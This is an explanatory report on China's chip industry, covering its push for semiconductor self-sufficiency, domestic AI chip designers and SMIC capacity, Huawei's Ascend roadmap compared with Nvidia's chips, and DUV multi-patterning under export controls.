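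Chinese toolmakers have also increased their share of the home market, mostly since the controls began. Before the controls, Chinese machines made up 10 to 15 percent of sales in China. CSIS reports that their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, above the Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. In etching and thin-film deposition, it is 40 percent. The Economics Observatory also lists cleaning and polishing as strengths. China still depends on foreign machines for lithography, applying and developing the resist, measurement and implanting charged atoms. Since each layer of a chip goes through most of these steps, a factory with Chinese etching machines may still need Dutch and Japanese equipment to run.

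China was already strong in packaging, and its companies held 38 percent of the world market for contract packaging and testing in 2020. The state also put at least $16 billion into memory factories from 2016, and two of the companies founded that year, YMTC and CXMT, now compete with foreign producers in ordinary memory.

The money bought much less in advanced manufacturing. SMIC's share of the world's foundry revenue rose from 5 percent in 2019 to about 6 percent in mid-2025, while TSMC's rose from 54 percent to about 70 percent. CSIS calls the result a "disruptive failure," meaning that China has improved in absolute terms and disrupted the world market but remains far behind in the most valuable parts of the industry. Chinese chip companies put 9.2 percent of their sales into research and development, compared with 17.7 percent for American companies.

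Some of the money was lost on bad projects. By 2021 Chinese companies had announced more than 110 factories worth $196 billion, though the Semiconductor Industry Association notes that actual investment was much lower. Forty were operating, 38 production lines were under construction and 14 projects had stopped. Hongxin in Wuhan, one of the most notorious failures, planned to invest 128 billion yuan and make 7 nm chips but collapsed without producing any. Tsinghua Unigroup, the conglomerate that owned YMTC, defaulted on several large bonds. In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities investigated several managers of the Big Fund, including its president.

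CSIS links such waste to a pattern in which regional governments favour local companies regardless of quality and weak companies stay in business too long. Beijing has begun to push for mergers through the third phase of the Big Fund and the new five-year plan.

### What the self-sufficiency rates measure

Several quite different percentages go by the name of self-sufficiency.

| Figure | Year | What it measures | Source |
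|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Around 2021 | Share of Chinese chip demand that domestic suppliers could meet | American Affairs |
| 33% | 2024 | Share of China's chip supply that comes from Chinese companies | Nikkei, cited by TrendForce |
| About 30% | 2025 | Domestically produced chips as a share of Chinese consumption | CSIS |
| 35% | 2025 | Chinese machines as a share of China's chip equipment market | CSIS |
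| 50% | 2026 (projection) | Chinese share of China's AI chip market | TrendForce, cited by CSIS |

The overall rates for 2024 and 2025 come from different calculations, so they do not show a decline. "Domestically produced" could include chips from foreign-owned factories in China, which had 30 percent of the country's wafer capacity in 2021. Either way, China fell far short of its 70 percent target.

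The self-sufficiency rate can also rise without any increase in production. Suppose China buys 100 chips, 33 of them Chinese. If its supply of foreign chips then falls from 67 to 33, its self-sufficiency rises from 33 to 50 percent, though it has a third fewer chips. This matters most for AI chips, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted sales of foreign ones in China. Chinese companies could hold 50 percent of their home market while producing about 3 percent as much AI computing power as American companies.

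The newest target, 80 percent by 2030, comes from executives, not the government. *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency* (Manners, 2026) reports that thirteen industry leaders, including the chairmen of YMTC and Naura, China's largest toolmaker, proposed it in a five-year roadmap. Both companies would gain from policies that favour Chinese suppliers.

The roadmap also calls for a tested 7 nm production line that uses only Chinese equipment, and for stable production at 14 nm. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips with foreign machines, so the 14 nm goal presumably refers to Chinese machines as well. The 2014 guidelines had set a 2020 target for mass production at 14 nm but did not require Chinese machines.

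## Designing AI chips in-house and hiring engineers from abroad

Many Chinese companies can design AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen of them were competing for SMIC's 7 nm production in July 2026, and describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. Some of these companies, such as Cambricon, make their money by selling chips, while others belong to internet groups that need large numbers of chips for their own data centres.

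### Why a company designs its own chip

Price is one reason companies design their own AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips sell for roughly seven times their estimated production cost. Some of the difference pays for Nvidia's engineers and software, but much of it is profit. A company with its own chip avoids paying that profit but has to pay for the design, so it needs large volumes. A $500 million design would add $50,000 to each chip's cost in a run of 10,000, but only $1,000 in a run of 500,000.

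A cloud company also knows which models its customers run and can design its chips for them. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) applies this argument to Alibaba. Chinese companies have another reason to design their own chips that Google and Amazon lack, because an American rule can cut off their supply of Nvidia chips at short notice, as one did with the H20 in April 2025.

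The designer has to decide whether the chip is for training models or for inference, which means answering queries with a finished model. Training requires thousands of closely linked chips, while inference takes far fewer at a time, so inference is an easier place to start.

Companies designing their own chips also choose how general to make them. A graphics processor (GPU) can run many kinds of calculation. A more specialised chip saves energy by devoting its circuits to the few operations that its owner's models use most, but it may become less useful if the models change. Deng reported that TrendForce expected specialised chips from Chinese internet companies to take 23 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026.

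Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei built its own platform, which gives it more control but means extra work for customers who switch. Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, stayed closer to CUDA, and TrendForce reports that this helped it win orders from the phone operator China Mobile. Wang (2026) reports in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* that Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, published the code of its software in July 2026, so outside developers can adapt it.

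The choice of foundry is hard to reverse. Each foundry gives designers a kit of design rules and process data, and the kits are not interchangeable, as Zheng (2026) explains in the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*. Moving a chip to another foundry often takes months because engineers must rework the layout, order new reticles, wait for a trial batch and let customers test it.

TSMC made Cambricon's 2021 chip, the Siyuan 290, at 7 nm. SMIC probably makes its successor, the 590, on a 7 nm-class process called N+2, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). The 590 entered volume production in 2024, and TrendForce estimates that it is only 15 to 20 percent faster than the 290, because the manufacturing process had not advanced by a generation.

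### The main programmes

The shipment figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which credits them to TrendForce and the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. Most of the foundry entries are based on TrendForce's analysis of Cambricon.

| Designer | Main AI chips | Use | Maker | Shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
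| HiSilicon (Huawei) | Ascend 910C, 950 | Training and inference | SMIC | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu 810E, M890 | Training and inference | SMIC | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | P800; M100 planned for 2026 | M100 mainly for inference | SMIC; Samsung packages some P800s | 116,000 |
| ByteDance | "SeedChip", in development | Inference | In talks with Samsung in early 2026 | None |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590, 690 | Inference for Alibaba Cloud, among other uses | SMIC | 116,000 |
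| Hygon | DCU series | General AI computing | Undisclosed | 83,000 |
| MetaX | C600 | General AI computing | SMIC | 66,000 |
| Moore Threads | S5000 | General AI computing | SMIC | Not listed separately |

Sources disagree about which SMIC process Huawei uses. In December 2025, TrendForce said Huawei's high-end chips used N+2. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that the latest Ascends use N+3, an enhanced version meant to perform like 5 nm. The difference matters because TrendForce put the yield of SMIC's processes beyond N+2 at only about 20 percent.

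Alibaba has moved fastest among the internet companies. Its chip unit, T-Head, had delivered 470,000 chips in total by February 2026, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba’s T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments, Expands Amid Unclear IPO Timeline* (2026), and more than 560,000 by May, according to Cheng's *Alibaba unveils new AI chip* (2026). Deliveries averaged roughly 30,000 a month between those dates, up from 22,000 a month in 2025.

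In November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Training a leading model would be a harder test of the chips than inference, but Wu's statement would still be true if Nvidia chips did part of the training.

T-Head's next chip, the V900, has 216 gigabytes of memory and three times the performance of the M890, according to company figures in *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026). In May T-Head planned to release it in the third quarter of 2027 (Yicai Global, *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*), but by September it had brought mass production forward to the first quarter (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*). The following chip, the J900, will also enter mass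 production in 2027, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (Global Times, 2026), though the May roadmap had scheduled its launch for 2028.

These are plans, and the V900 was probably at an early stage when T-Head presented it. TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) reports that in August Alibaba expected its "second-generation" chip to go to the foundry in the second half of the year. This was presumably the V900, since the M890 was already on sale.

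Baidu has been designing chips for longer. South Korea's Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip at 14 nm, according to Evertiq's *Baidu and Samsung Electronics collaborate on production of AI chip*. The current P800 is comparable in computing power to Nvidia's A100 of 2020, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026). TechInsights also took P800s apart and found two versions of the package, one by Samsung and one by a Chinese manufacturer, which fit the same socket, according to its *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026). Baidu can therefore lose one packaging supplier without redesigning its servers. It plans to make the M100 and its 2027 successor, the M300, with domestic suppliers, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Chip Unit Kunlunxin Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

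Kunlunxin reportedly asked investors who wanted shares in its stock market listing to buy chips worth three to seven times as much. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify. Kunlunxin's sales may become harder to interpret, because chips bought to get shares are weak evidence of demand.

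ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began hiring chip specialists by 2022 and in 2024 was working with the American designer Broadcom on a chip for TSMC to make, according to TechRound. In February 2026 unnamed sources told Reuters that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung over manufacturing instead. TechNode's *ByteDance said to be developing AI chip* (2026) reported that, according to the sources, ByteDance wanted samples by the end of March and at least 100,000 chips during the year. The Decoder's *Bytedance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* reported that the talks also covered scarce memory chips. These may have been as valuable to ByteDance as the manufacturing.

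Among the independents, Cambricon planned to ship up to 300,000 of its 590 and 690 chips in 2026, though TrendForce warned that large-scale production of the 690 could slip to the second half of the year. Cambricon is also developing future chips with Alibaba, a competitor, according to Nikkei Asia. Hygon's chips work with mainstream AI software and have become a leading domestic alternative to the A100. Revenue from them was 2.74 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, up 45 percent from a year earlier. MetaX and Moore Threads are smaller. Zheng's supply-chain source considers production of MetaX's C600 fairly safe from interruption because Chinese factories can now do nearly all of the work.

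### Who gets the factory capacity

Central and local governments help decide how much advanced capacity each designer receives, two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told Nikkei Asia. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, T-Head and Sugon, then smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Sugon is a server maker and Hygon's largest shareholder, so its allocation may well serve Hygon's chips. Nikkei's account agrees with an earlier Wall Street Journal report, cited in TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*, that the authorities were rationing SMIC's output in Huawei's favour. The Journal also relied on unnamed sources.

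The number of wafers a chip designer receives can matter more than the quality of its design. Suppose a designer receives 1,000 wafers a month, and about 90 of its 600-square-millimetre logic dies fit on each wafer. At a yield of 40 percent, 36 dies per wafer work, which gives 36,000 working dies a month, or 18,000 chips if each chip needs two. Better engineering might make each chip 20 percent faster, but losing half the wafers would halve the number of chips.

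Capacity was very tight at the end of 2026. An analyst told Zheng that designers had already divided up nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would arrive only in the second half. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its total capacity, including older processes, in the third quarter. It slowed engineering and research wafers to meet urgent orders, which could delay future chips because designers need trial batches before mass production.

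Chinese companies that design AI chips can get little help from foreign foundries. In November 2024 TSMC told them that it was suspending production for them at 7 nm and below, and Samsung reportedly sent its Chinese customers a similar notice, according to TechNode's *Samsung joins TSMC to halt supply of sub-7nm chips to China* (2024). Foreign foundries could still make some less powerful chips at 16 nm and below, as long as the foundry or an approved packaging company certified that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

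A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended this option for designers headquartered in China. They now need an official classification of the chip in advance or an export licence. Zheng explains that the rule most affects phone processors, car chips and chips for optical links. It may also affect AI chips indirectly, since some of those products will now compete with them for the same Chinese factories.

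Huawei is trying to build its own factories, which SemiAnalysis expected to free capacity at SMIC for other designers, including Cambricon. Even so, Zheng's supply-chain source expects Huawei to deliver more AI chips than any other Chinese designer in 2027, with T-Head second.

### Hiring engineers from Taiwan and South Korea

Chinese chip designers have drawn on foreign companies for talent. The founder of Moore Threads used to run Nvidia's business in China, and MetaX's founders came from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia. Manufacturing experience is harder to find, because few companies have ever produced advanced chips in volume.

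The best-known recruit is Liang Mong-Song. He joined TSMC in 1992, became a senior research director and left in 2009. He taught at a South Korean university with ties to Samsung, then joined the company in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14 nm chips.

Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. The company began volume production at 14 nm two years later, and in 2023 a Huawei phone turned out to contain a 7 nm processor from SMIC. Three people told Nikkei Asia that Liang was the top technical adviser when SMIC copied its advanced process from Shanghai to its Beijing plants. Thousands of engineers worked on this progress, so Liang's own contribution is hard to determine.

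Chinese companies also try to hire people who have operated ASML's machines at foreign factories. Huawei has reportedly hired veterans of TSMC, Intel and Micron for a research centre in Shanghai, and former ASML employees have joined Chinese lithography projects.

Taiwan requires Chinese companies to get permission before they operate there, and its investigators look for firms that recruit through disguised subsidiaries. In March 2025, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating eleven Chinese companies and had searched 34 locations. It alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa as cover for a Taiwanese office.

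Court cases over stolen technology have had mixed results. Engineers from the American memory maker Micron moved to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that was developing memory for the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua (JHICC). A Taiwanese court fined UMC NT$100 million in 2020, which an appeal court later cut to NT$20 million. UMC also pleaded guilty in the United States and paid $60 million, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. American sanctions had hurt Jinhua more than the trial had. Nikkei Asia reports that the company is now a test site for Chinese chipmaking equipment.

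South Korean courts have given harsher sentences. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of Samsung memory. They alleged that one researcher copied hundreds of production steps by hand, which would have left no trace on Samsung's computers.

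Such notes are valuable because they contain process recipes, which give the order of the steps and the temperatures, gases and times for each. An experienced engineer can also recognise what a pattern of defects means and which machine to check, which might save a new factory months of trial and error. But engineers cannot bring with them the machines, the suppliers who maintain them or years of production data. Each recipe is tuned to particular machines, so a factory with different equipment has to adjust it and build up its own data.

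Hiring experienced engineers from abroad also helps SMIC less as its manufacturing advances. TSMC's first 7 nm process, in 2018, used only DUV lithography, so its veterans had solved many of the problems that SMIC faced at 7 nm. At 5 nm, both TSMC and Samsung used EUV machines, which SMIC cannot buy. No foreign company has mass-produced 5 nm chips without them, so SMIC cannot hire engineers from abroad who have done it.

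## How far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's

Tobin's article reported Huawei's estimate that it needed almost two more years to match Nvidia's current chips. The estimate probably refers to the Ascend 960, which Huawei then planned to release in the last quarter of 2027. By Huawei's specifications, the 960 will calculate about as fast as Nvidia's H200, the best chip the United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell in China. But Nvidia's current chips in February 2026 were Blackwells, which the 960 will match only in memory. Huawei plans to match their calculating speed in 2028, but only for 4-bit numbers.

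### Huawei's roadmap and its revision

Huawei announced its chip plans in a September 2025 keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing speed of the last. He also repeated an earlier warning that mainland China would lag in manufacturing technology "for a relatively long time".

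The 950 comes in two versions, which use the same logic dies but different memory. Each is named for the jobs it suits, the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training. A language model answers a query in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to read the model from memory again for each token.

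In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 in the same way and brought it forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR is to follow in the third quarter, one quarter early, and the 970 and 980 in 2028 and 2029, according to *ascend 910*, a reference page on Glenn Lockwood's website.

The table compares these plans with Nvidia's chips. Speeds are in petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 910C's figures, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the memory figures in the 2025 plan. The revised plan comes from a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The B300's speeds are shown as ranges because Nvidia sells versions with slightly different speeds.

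| Chip | Date | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | None (0.8 at 16 bits) | None | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960, 2025 plan | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT, 2026 plan | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
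| Ascend 960PR, 2026 plan | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970, 2025 plan | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970, 2026 plan | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | None | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | None | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5–5 | 13.5–15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | About 17 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

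The 960DT is the old 960 with a new name and an earlier release date. Huawei changed the other chips more. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR has double the 4-bit speed Huawei had led people to expect. The 970's 4-bit speed rose from 8 to 14 petaflops, while its 8-bit speed fell slightly.

Somala and Bye describe the revised goal as a sevenfold improvement over two generations, from 2 to 14 petaflops at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the improvement over the same two generations is only 3.6-fold. Much of the new speed therefore comes from using shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits. Nvidia did the same with the B300.

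### Years behind and times slower

Accounts of the gap often mix up the date on which Huawei matches a particular Nvidia chip, the age of that chip by then, and the ratio in speed between the companies' best chips on a given day. If Nvidia doubled its speed every year and Huawei matched each Nvidia chip four years later, Nvidia's newest chip would always be 16 times faster than Huawei's. If Nvidia improved by only 60 percent a year, the same four-year lag would mean a ratio of between 6 and 7. The ratio can therefore grow if Nvidia starts improving faster, even when the lag in years stays the same.

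Taking Huawei's revised plans at face value, the lag depends on what one measures:

| Huawei chip | Measure | Nvidia chip it reaches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, late 2026 | Memory bandwidth | H100, 2022 | About 4 years |
| 960DT, early 2027 | 8-bit speed | H100, 2022 | More than 4 years |
| 960DT, early 2027 | Memory bandwidth | B200, late 2024 | A little over 2 years |
| 970, 2028 | 4-bit speed | B300, 2025 | About 3 years |
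| 980, 2029 | 8-bit speed | B200, late 2024 | 4 to 5 years |

The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, because Nvidia improved only the memory. When the 960DT passes the H200 in early 2027, the H200 will be almost three years old, and Nvidia will have offered its calculating speed since 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It based this on Huawei's 2025 roadmap, from which it expected the 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. Somala and Bye still put the lag at "around four years" in their summary, written a week after Huawei revised its plans. Today's 950 is more than four years behind in calculation, since it has only half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, though the 950DT's memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

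The shorter lags in memory bandwidth are the least certain, because they depend on Chinese companies supplying much faster memory than they do now, and in large quantities.

The ratio of Nvidia's chip performance to Huawei's jumps with every launch. McGuire put it at about five in December 2025, using the measure in the American export rules, on which Nvidia's B300 scores 60,000 and Huawei's 910C about 12,800. Epoch AI puts it at about seven in 2026. It also used the B300, but divided that chip's 13.5 petaflops by the 2 petaflops of Huawei's 950, which had by then replaced the stronger 910C as the company's flagship.

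Epoch AI also expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027, based on 35 petaflops for Rubin and 2 for the 950. That made sense under the old roadmap, which had the 950 as Huawei's newest chip for most of the year. If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter with 4 petaflops, the ratio would fall to about 9, with a similar ratio at 8 bits. The 960PR would lower the 4-bit ratio to about 4 from the third quarter, but only for jobs that don't need faster memory. McGuire's forecast that the ratio would reach 17 by the second half of 2027 also predates the roadmap change.

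The accelerated roadmap would therefore undo much of the predicted widening of the gap, at least until Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, due in 2028. Customers also can't necessarily buy a chip in quantity when it launches. McGuire expected a 960 launched in the fourth quarter of 2027 to become widely available only in 2028, and the 960DT could take just as long after its launch.

Huawei has kept to its dates so far. The 950PR went on sale on 20 March 2026, within the promised quarter, in a card called the Atlas 350. But Xu had promised 2 petaflops at 4 bits, and the card reaches only 1.56. The fastest version of the 950PR in Huawei's technical documents reaches 1.78.

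According to a Chinese analysis that TrendForce cites, the 950PR has nearly three times the computing power of Nvidia's H20, a deliberately weakened chip. By McGuire's figures, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, so the 950PR has less than half as much as the H200.

### Why the 950 is weaker than the 910C

At 16 bits, Huawei's 910C can do 800 trillion operations per second. The best version of the 950DT, which replaces it as the flagship, can do only 547 trillion, making it about a third slower, which is unusual for a new flagship chip.

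The main reason is that Huawei made the dies smaller. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400, which is 40 percent less silicon. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose less mature process makes large dies expensive.

Epoch AI's example of a phone chip gives an idea of what Huawei gains from smaller dies. At the flaw density in that example, about 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer holds roughly 80 of the larger dies, of which 14 would work, enough for 7 chips at two dies each. It holds about 140 of the smaller dies, of which 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. Together, the 25 weaker chips would calculate about 2.4 times as fast as the 7 stronger ones. SMIC does not publish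 its yields, and the example ignores packaging losses, but it shows why a slower chip can be the better choice for a company short of wafers.

Huawei also sells the 950 with different numbers of working cores, the units that do the calculations. The 950DT comes with 36, 32 or 28 cores, and the 950PR with 32 or 28. Chipmakers commonly switch off faulty cores and sell the chip as a slower model, so this is probably another way to get more usable chips from each wafer.

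McGuire sees the drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC made few or no 910Cs. The smaller dies are consistent with that explanation, but also with SMIC having made many 910Cs at a poor yield.

The 950 does have advantages over the older 910C, which has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Software can convert a model to 16 bits, but the 910C then runs it at 800 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,000 trillion for the 950 at 8 bits. The 950 also devotes some of its silicon to running code written in the style of Nvidia's CUDA, which should make it easier to program.

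The two versions of the 950 differ more in memory than in computing speed. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory for it. This makes it worse than the 910C for decode. Epoch AI considers the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a card for workstations and servers, its closest Nvidia equivalent, with the same memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Of the two versions, Epoch AI compares only the 950DT with the B300.

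### Measured performance

The best-known measurement of an Ascend chip is still from early 2025, when DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. McGuire cites this result in arguing that the H200 is far better for training than any chip available in China. That may well be true, but an inference test is weak evidence for it, because training spreads one calculation across thousands of chips and so depends more on their links and software. The result is also almost two years old and does not apply to the 950, which has a different design.

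A more recent claim is much more favourable to Huawei. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, as many as rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a server product built around the B300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*).

This comparison involves different models as well as different chips. A model that needs less calculation or less memory traffic per token will run faster on any hardware, so M4 might also be much faster on a GB300. Software makes a large difference too. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which the same GB300 system delivered 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. MiniMax's result still shows that the 950DT can serve a modern model at a useful speed. A fair test of the chips would run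 the same model on both, with well-tuned software and the same response time for each user.

### What a dollar buys, and for which job

Nvidia's B300 performs about 7 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's 950DT, but only 3.4 times as many per dollar at prices assumed by Epoch AI. Those prices are $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no authoritative price. The B300 then provides 0.34 trillion operations per second for each dollar, and the 950DT provides 0.10 trillion.

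The advantage disappears in memory bandwidth. The B300 has 8 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4, but the 950DT is half the price, so both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar. The 144-gigabyte 950DT also has half the B300's memory. Huawei offers a 96-gigabyte version as well, which Epoch AI assumes is the one Huawei is shipping in 2026. If that version cost the same, buyers would get a third less memory for their money.

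These comparisons depend heavily on the assumed prices. The 950DT would have to cost about $5,900 to match the B300's 4-bit speed per dollar. If it cost $25,000 instead of the assumed $20,000, it would also trail the B300 in bandwidth per dollar.

Whether calculation speed or memory bandwidth matters more depends on how many calculations a job does with each byte it reads from memory. The 950DT can do 500 four-bit operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, and the B300 can do about 1,700. If a job needs fewer than 500 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the B300 is only twice as fast. Above 1,700, calculation speed limits both, and the B300 is almost seven times as fast. Between those points, its advantage grows steadily.

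Decode usually takes few operations per byte read. Each byte holds two of the model's 4-bit numbers, and each number needs a multiplication and an addition per token, so serving one user takes about four operations per byte. A data centre can serve many users each time it reads the model, which raises the number of operations per byte. By this simplified estimate, the 950DT's calculating speed becomes the limit at about 125 simultaneous users, and the B300's at about 420. A service that gives fast answers to a few users at a time therefore gets about as much for its money from either chip, while one that handles large batches does better with the B300.

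Prefill processes thousands of tokens at once, so calculating speed matters most, and Nvidia's advantage per dollar is close to the full 3.4 times. The same applies to long documents and to AI agents that keep rereading a growing record of their work. The 950PR may be a better buy than the 950DT for prefill because its slower memory is cheaper.

Training also depends mostly on calculation, but developers still do most training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits and the assumed prices, the B300 does a little over twice as much calculation per dollar as Huawei's chip. The extra 4-bit speed on Huawei's revised roadmap will help inference more than training.

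A chip's memory size determines which models fit on it. TrendForce notes that a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. It would barely fit on the larger 950DT, with almost no room left for users' conversations. At 4 bits each, the parameters take about 35 gigabytes, and the model fits easily on any of these chips.

All of these figures leave out electricity, servers and networking, which cost more per unit of computing power when a buyer needs several weak chips to replace one strong one. A company in China cannot legally buy a B300, so the H200 is the more relevant alternative where both governments allow it. An H200 offers more 8-bit speed per dollar than a $20,000 950DT if it costs less than about $40,000, and more bandwidth per dollar if it costs less than $24,000.

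## Printing advanced chips without ASML's best machines

SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei without EUV lithography, which foreign foundries rely on at 5 nm and below. It uses DUV machines instead and patterns each of the finest layers in several steps. Its best process now packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6 nm-class process, but only half as densely as the process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chip.

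### Why DUV needs several steps

Engineers describe a fine pattern by its pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

p = 2k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k depends on how well the factory controls the process. It can't go below 0.25, and 0.28 is about as good as production gets.

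The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193 nm light and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a k of 0.28, they can print a pitch of 80 nm. ASML's standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but their 13.5 nm wavelength is 14 times shorter, so the same k would give a pitch of 23 nm. In practice, factories can print only about a 32 nm pitch in a single EUV exposure.

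One DUV exposure is enough for 28 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Anything much finer needs multi-patterning, which uses several exposures. The simplest version prints every second line, shifts the pattern slightly and prints the lines in between. Each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, or some gaps will be too narrow and others too wide.

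Self-aligned patterning avoids part of this problem by getting several lines from a single exposure. SemiAnalysis worked out how SMIC probably uses it to make the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors:

1. A DUV machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 128 nm.
2. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film, then etch it off the tops, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line.
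3. A further etch removes the original lines. The walls remain, with twice as many of them at a pitch of 64 nm.
4. The factory uses these walls as its new starting lines and repeats the process, which brings the pitch down to 32 nm.

Doing this once is called double patterning, and doing it twice is quadruple patterning. The process produces long parallel lines, so the factory needs extra exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap. The spacing between lines also depends on the film's thickness, and a small error in thickness affects lines across the whole wafer.

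Multi-patterning takes more machine time and adds more chances for error. Manufacturers that can choose often prefer EUV. ASML's chief executive told analysts in July 2026 that some memory makers were replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because they were cheaper, Tom's Hardware reported.

### What China can buy from ASML

China can't buy any of ASML's EUV machines. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, July 2026) that Dutch export controls also restrict some of the more advanced DUV machines, but that Chinese factories still buy large numbers of less advanced ones. Tom's Hardware reports that the factories have also spent two years getting more out of the DUV machines they bought earlier, using upgrades from secondary channels.

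China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026. The company expected around 20 percent for the whole year, down from 33 percent in 2025. If ASML's total sales are about the same in both halves, China's share would have to rise to about 24 percent in the second half to reach that figure. A falling share does not necessarily mean that China is buying fewer machines, because ASML's sales elsewhere may have grown.

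In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would go further than the current controls. It names SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and would cut them off from ASML's immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and a matching bill is in the Senate. Neither had become law by late July.

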